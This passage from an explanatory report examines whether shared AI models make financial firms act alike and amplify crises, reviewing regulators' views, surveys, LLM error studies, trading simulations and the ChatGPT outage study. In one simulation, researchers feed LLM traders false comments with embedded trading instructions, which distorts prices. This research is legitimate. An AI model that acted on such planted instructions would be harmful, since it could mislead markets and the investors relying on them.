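If the ten lenders form their own estimates, ranging evenly from 77 to 95 per cent and averaging 86, four of them run. Two more run after bad news lowers every estimate by 3 percentage points. If all ten instead rely on one shared estimate of 86 per cent, nobody runs at first, but everybody runs when the same news lowers it to 83 per cent.

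| | Lenders running before the bad news | Lenders running after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate estimates, averaging 86% and then 83% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| One shared estimate of 86% and then 83% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Sharing an estimate prevents the small withdrawals that happen on ordinary days, but it means a minor piece of news can cause a complete run. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect calmer days but also "fatter tails", meaning that extreme outcomes become more likely. The example may overstate the benefit of diversity, because in a real market four early withdrawals could frighten the other six into withdrawing. Even so, a slow run would give the authorities time to respond, which they may not have in a run by AI systems.

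### Supervisors' own AI, and the proposed remedies

In 2021 Danielsson and colleagues were wary of letting the authorities use AI to protect the financial system as a whole. A supervisor's AI would draw on the same public data and risk methods as the banks' systems, so it would probably miss the same dangers. Using it to control how much risk banks take would make the banks more alike. Its fixed objectives would also make it predictable, so traders could learn to exploit it. Danielsson and colleagues recommended scrutinising such uses heavily and rejecting them if these problems arose. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) predicted that AI would spread by stealth even if the authorities preferred caution.

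Later versions of the 2024 paper shifted their emphasis to how the authorities could keep up with the private sector. Danielsson and Uthemann proposed that the authorities monitor the use of AI, develop their own AI systems and expertise, and connect those systems directly to the ones firms use. A supervisor could then, for instance, query every large bank's system about how it would respond to a given shock and add up the answers. This would supply some of the data on correlation that the FSB lacks.

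They also proposed automated crisis facilities, which would provide support without waiting for a committee to meet. Suppose a facility in the example above guaranteed that lenders who stayed would get back at least 95. Staying would then pay off whenever the chance of others staying was above 30 per cent, and none of the ten would run. But firms that are sure of a rescue may take more risk. Danielsson and colleagues noted in 2021 that authorities keep their intentions vague to discourage this, and an automatic facility would remove much of that vagueness.

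The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the European Union's financial system, adds competition policy to these remedies. Its advisory scientific committee examined AI in a December 2025 report, *AI and systemic risk*. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a SUERF policy note on the same analysis, identifies high barriers to entry for AI suppliers as a source of risk and recommends competition and consumer protection policies alongside changes to financial supervision. More competition would address Gensler's problem better than Danielsson's. It would give firms a wider choice of models, but if Danielsson is right, competing suppliers would converge on similar ones.

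### Where the three accounts differ

The FSB's account covers most of Gensler's, since it lists dependence on common suppliers as one of several causes of similarity. Gensler goes further by predicting that a few platforms will dominate and that a crisis will follow. Danielsson differs more sharply from the FSB. He argues that firms may increase the risk to the system by carefully choosing the best available risk model, contrary to the FSB's 2026 reasoning about responsible adoption.

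| | FSB | Gensler | Danielsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of similarity | Common suppliers and data, and imitation | A few dominant base models and data sources | Convergence on the best way to measure and manage risk |
| Role of speed | Makes the effects worse | Minor | Central: firms may all run before anyone can respond |
| Who must act | Firms and national authorities | Regulators with powers over the whole system | Authorities with their own AI and automatic facilities |
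| What would count against it | Users of the same models acting differently under stress | Firms spreading across many unrelated models and datasets | Better models leaving portfolios as varied as before |

Danielsson's account is the hardest to test because he expects a long calm before the crisis, and markets would also stay calm if AI had made them safer. A paper with nearly the same title as his, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), proposes a test that might help by comparing how much investment firms' returns differ in calm and turbulent markets. The returns of firms that use AI should stay close together even under stress if AI makes the firms err together, but should spread out if the trouble comes from debt, because some firms have to sell faster than others. The test relies on the holdings that large US investment managers disclose each quarter, so it could miss a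 run that started and ended within an afternoon.

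## How far the evidence supports the argument

The evidence on adoption and convergence comes mostly from surveys of firms. To study similarity and amplification, researchers have given LLMs exam questions and trading tasks, built simulated markets, and examined records of real trading.

### What financial firms use AI for

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, gives detailed figures for the UK. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, three quarters of the firms used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses this figure while the regulators carry out a new survey.

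A firm counts as a user whether it runs a trading system or a chatbot for its staff, so the degree of automation matters more to the argument than the number of users. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AI made decisions fully autonomously in 2 per cent of the surveyed uses. Some decision-making was automated in 55 per cent, and in about a quarter of these the AI could make a range of decisions but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Most uses had little impact, for example because they affected few customers.

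How widely AI is used in trading depends on what counts as AI. Chapter 3 of the IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* put algorithmic trading at about 70 per cent of US share trading, but an algorithm can follow simple fixed rules. Trading firms told the Dutch markets regulator that 80 to 100 per cent of their algorithms on the Euronext exchange used machine learning in some way, although this may include tools that only produce a signal. Exchange-traded funds that let AI choose and adjust their portfolios were tiny, with less than $1 billion in total. Most of the firms the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI that traded without human oversight, and all of them expected people to stay involved for another three to five years.

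Hedge funds have gone further. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified US hedge funds that use AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. These funds made up 2.7 per cent of the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024, according to the NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because Chen and colleagues counted only funds that mention AI techniques in their strategy descriptions. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

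These figures are also becoming out of date. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an industry moving quickly towards generative AI and increasingly autonomous agents. None of the figures above measures how many loans AI approves or refuses, so the adoption premise is harder to judge for credit than for trading.

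### How many models firms depend on

A third of the AI uses in the UK survey came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The other two thirds were in-house, which limits convergence. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) noted that foundation models, which Gensler expects to dominate, accounted for 17 per cent of uses.

The top three outside suppliers in each category made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers. Concentration was highest in cloud computing, where, as in chips, it matters least to this premise. The figures for models and data are more relevant, but they cover only the AI that firms obtained from outside.

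Some of the industry shares the FSB's concern about suppliers. GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, warned in its response to the FSB's consultation on sound practices that some firms may come to rely on a few AI providers with whom they have little bargaining power. Each provider has its own safety controls and audit logs, which makes switching harder. GFMA wants the authorities to treat this concentration as a risk to the whole system rather than leave each firm to manage it. Its members would benefit from passing that responsibility on, but they are well placed to know how hard it is to change supplier.

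Freely downloadable models give firms more choice, and the IMF noted that they may weaken the largest developers' hold on the market. But experiments suggest that the models differ less than one would expect given how many there are.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on the right answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard of downloadable models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

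Two downloadable models agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. This suggests that firms that adapt the same base model may share some of its faults. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A bank that chooses a different supplier from its competitors may therefore gain less independence than it expects, particularly if it wants an accurate model.

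Exam questions are very different from trading, and models may choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles lending, in which 20 LLMs rated job applicants' résumés. They then simulated a market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if employers had ranked applicants independently and at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, since any sensible ranking puts weak applicants near the bottom. The rest resembles the FSB's concern about credit, because a borrower wrongly rejected by one lender's model may also be wrongly rejected by other lenders' models.

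Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured similarity in trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. One of them, Andrew Lo, also co-wrote the studies of August 2007. The team gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility and analysts' views. In each, the asset's price differed from its true value. The team set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to this difference and compared what was left.

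The leftover parts were more alike among more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging across any number of models would remove only about half of the variance in the leftover parts, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. At that correlation, the typical error of the average in the earlier example of 100 firms estimating a bond's value would be about 70 per cent of a single firm's error, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent. However, the leftover parts can include sensible responses to a trend as well as errors, and seven models are a small sample. Still, the result fits Danielsson's view that good models converge without a common supplier, and it weakens the case for competition among suppliers as a remedy.

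### How a model can herd less than people while its copies act alike

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested herding in the strict sense. They took an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run on 32 finance professionals in London and repeated it with four LLMs in place of the people. Eight traders take turns to trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing.

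In one version of the experiment, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the market-maker does not know whether the traders are informed, so the price adjusts too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable.

| Share of decisions that followed the trader's own signal | Finance professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
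| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |

The LLMs did not herd in either version. This was partly a weakness, because herding would have been the better choice in more than a third of their decisions in the second version. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the private signal and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the second version. A firm that adapts an LLM to make money would probably train it to herd when that is profitable, so the low rate of herding may not last in commercial use.

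Traders who ignore the crowd can still act alike. In one round, the price was 30 and every agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 chose not to trade if its signal was bad. One explained that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would gain nothing by trading. But most earlier trades had been sales, which should have led the agents to value the asset at less than 30. They made the same mistake without copying one another, because they all ran on the same model.

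Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, although the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If many firms had relied on the older model, news presented in an unfamiliar way could have misled them all at once.

The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, but firms in a real market often read the same news. Suppose 100 copies of a model each receive an independent signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and trade on it. The chance that half or more of them are wrong is less than one in 10,000. If all 100 instead trade on one equally reliable news report, there is a 30 per cent chance that they are all wrong. None of the copies herds in either case. Hansen and Lee explicitly excluded the danger of many firms using the same model from their study, so their results are weak evidence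 against the FSB's main concern.

### Simulated markets

Different instructions can make copies of one model trade differently. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market in which every trader ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The traders followed instructions to act as value investors, momentum traders or market-makers, even when they lost money. This supports the objection that customisation can preserve variety. But real firms' goals are more alike, so they may give their models much more similar instructions. Lopez-Lira raised correlated behaviour as a concern but did not measure it.

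In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had LLMs trade in a type of experiment in which human traders often create bubbles. The LLMs did not reliably reproduce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. A market of LLMs may therefore be calmer but less diverse than a market of people.

Ross and colleagues examined when this uniformity does harm. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLMs traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. As the share of LLMs increased, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike was useful because the models were right about which way the price should move.

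Ross and colleagues then gave every LLM eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of LLMs only, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in a market of noise traders only. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were harmless, but with the false comments the share that did so fell to 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 68 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

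The test was severe because real news is rarely unanimous and the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. The simulation also had no human traders for comparison, and people might have believed the comments too. But it does show that similar models can make prices more accurate on most days and less accurate when their shared information is wrong.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) applies the idea to wealth managers' customers, whose AI agents run on a few foundation models and use the same market data and risk models. When the agents sell, falling prices feed back into their risk checks, as in the earlier example of funds with identical risk limits. How far prices fall in any such simulation depends on how many outside buyers the researchers assume. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, calls flash crashes and simultaneous exits "mechanistically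 plausible", which fairly describes what simulations can establish.

### The record of AI-driven funds

The best evidence against the argument comes from data on real funds. Chen and colleagues compared the returns of AI-driven hedge funds with those of other hedge funds in the same strategy category. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds. If all the funds were equally volatile, the average return of 100 AI-driven funds would fluctuate about 18 per cent as much as a single fund's. For 100 of the other funds, the figure would be about 36 per cent. On this evidence, AI has widened the range of strategies, as Calvello predicted and as the FSB said it might in its more benign case.

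This is only partly reassuring. The data run from 2005 to 2024, so most of them predate the spread of LLMs. Gensler is also not worried about funds that build their own models. And an average over many years can hide a few weeks in which the funds all moved together; in August 2007, quantitative funds ran into trouble within days.

Chen and colleagues also provide evidence on the objection that crowding limits itself because crowded strategies stop making money. AI-driven funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds before 2017, but this advantage then faded to roughly zero. Crowding could explain the decline, although the low correlations suggest that the funds were not all making the same trades. Lower profits do not guarantee that funds will leave a crowded strategy safely. Some will leave gradually, but others may borrow more to keep their returns up, which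 makes a forced sale more likely.

In an article reprinted by CNBC Africa, the IMF reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replace their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund takes much longer than a year. Several of the AI-driven funds traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. This is weak evidence of amplification, because the funds were too small to move the market and heavier trading does not show that they all traded in the same direction.

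The IMF's evidence on algorithmic trading in general is mixed. Studies it reviewed found that algorithms make markets more liquid, meaning it is easier to trade without moving the price. But in the market for US government bonds, algorithms may also have led to rare and extreme shortages of liquidity. The IMF also found that sudden jumps in the prices of individual US shares had become less frequent. It concluded that most current AI extends older techniques, and that larger changes are a concern for the medium to long term.

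### What happened when ChatGPT went offline

The most direct evidence that a shared AI model affects real markets comes from outages. ChatGPT went completely offline 21 times during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading in 2,340 stocks during these outages with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days.

Individual investors traded 5.6 per cent less during the outages, which suggests that some had been using ChatGPT to decide what to trade. Volatility fell by 9 per cent. Its market-wide part fell by 27.5 per cent, more than twice as much as the company-specific part. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11 per cent of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17 per cent at other times.

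He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns their separate mistakes into a risk for the whole market. He calls this herding, though in this report's terms it is correlated behaviour. He says the Bank of England and other regulators have warned about this danger.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT helps people understand real news, so an outage keeps some well-informed investors from trading and prices move less. He tested this by checking whether price changes lasted. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individual investors was followed by further falls over the next few minutes, but prices recovered within days, as one would expect if the sellers had overreacted. Prices did not reverse in this way after heavy buying, and several of the key estimates are only just statistically significant at the weakest conventional level.

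The study has no data on what people asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. It also covers individual investors on mostly ordinary days, while the FSB is mainly concerned with financial firms in a crisis. It is good evidence that one widely used model can make trading more correlated, but weaker evidence that this correlation is harmful.

### Whether AI would be worse than what it replaces

People and older models already act alike, so AI adds to the danger only if it makes them act more alike. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) found that AI could predict the direction of 71 per cent of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. Managers evidently follow habits, but a market of predictable people can still be diverse if their habits differ, and a shared model could replace those different habits with one. The professionals in the London experiment, for example,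 sometimes ignored their own signals, but they did not all do so in the same way.

Ross and colleagues attribute the flash crash of May 2010 to algorithms with similar rules of thumb, and note that it briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The crash is a precedent for the amplification premise, but it also shows that markets can fail in this way without modern AI, so regulators would have to worry about correlated trading even if no firm used an LLM.

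Researchers can check some of the argument's predictions. If using AI were enough to make funds trade alike, Chen and colleagues should have found higher correlations among AI-driven hedge funds, but they found lower ones. To run the same test on funds that share an LLM, researchers would need to know which funds those are. A sceptic might say that the whole argument, not just Danielsson's version, is hard to refute while nobody knows which models firms use. In its response to the FSB, GFMA treated correlated model failures, herding and procyclicality as possibilities still to be evaluated, and suggested that firms' own practices would provide a foundation for evaluating them. Those practices could produce useful records about each firm, but not about the similarities between firms.
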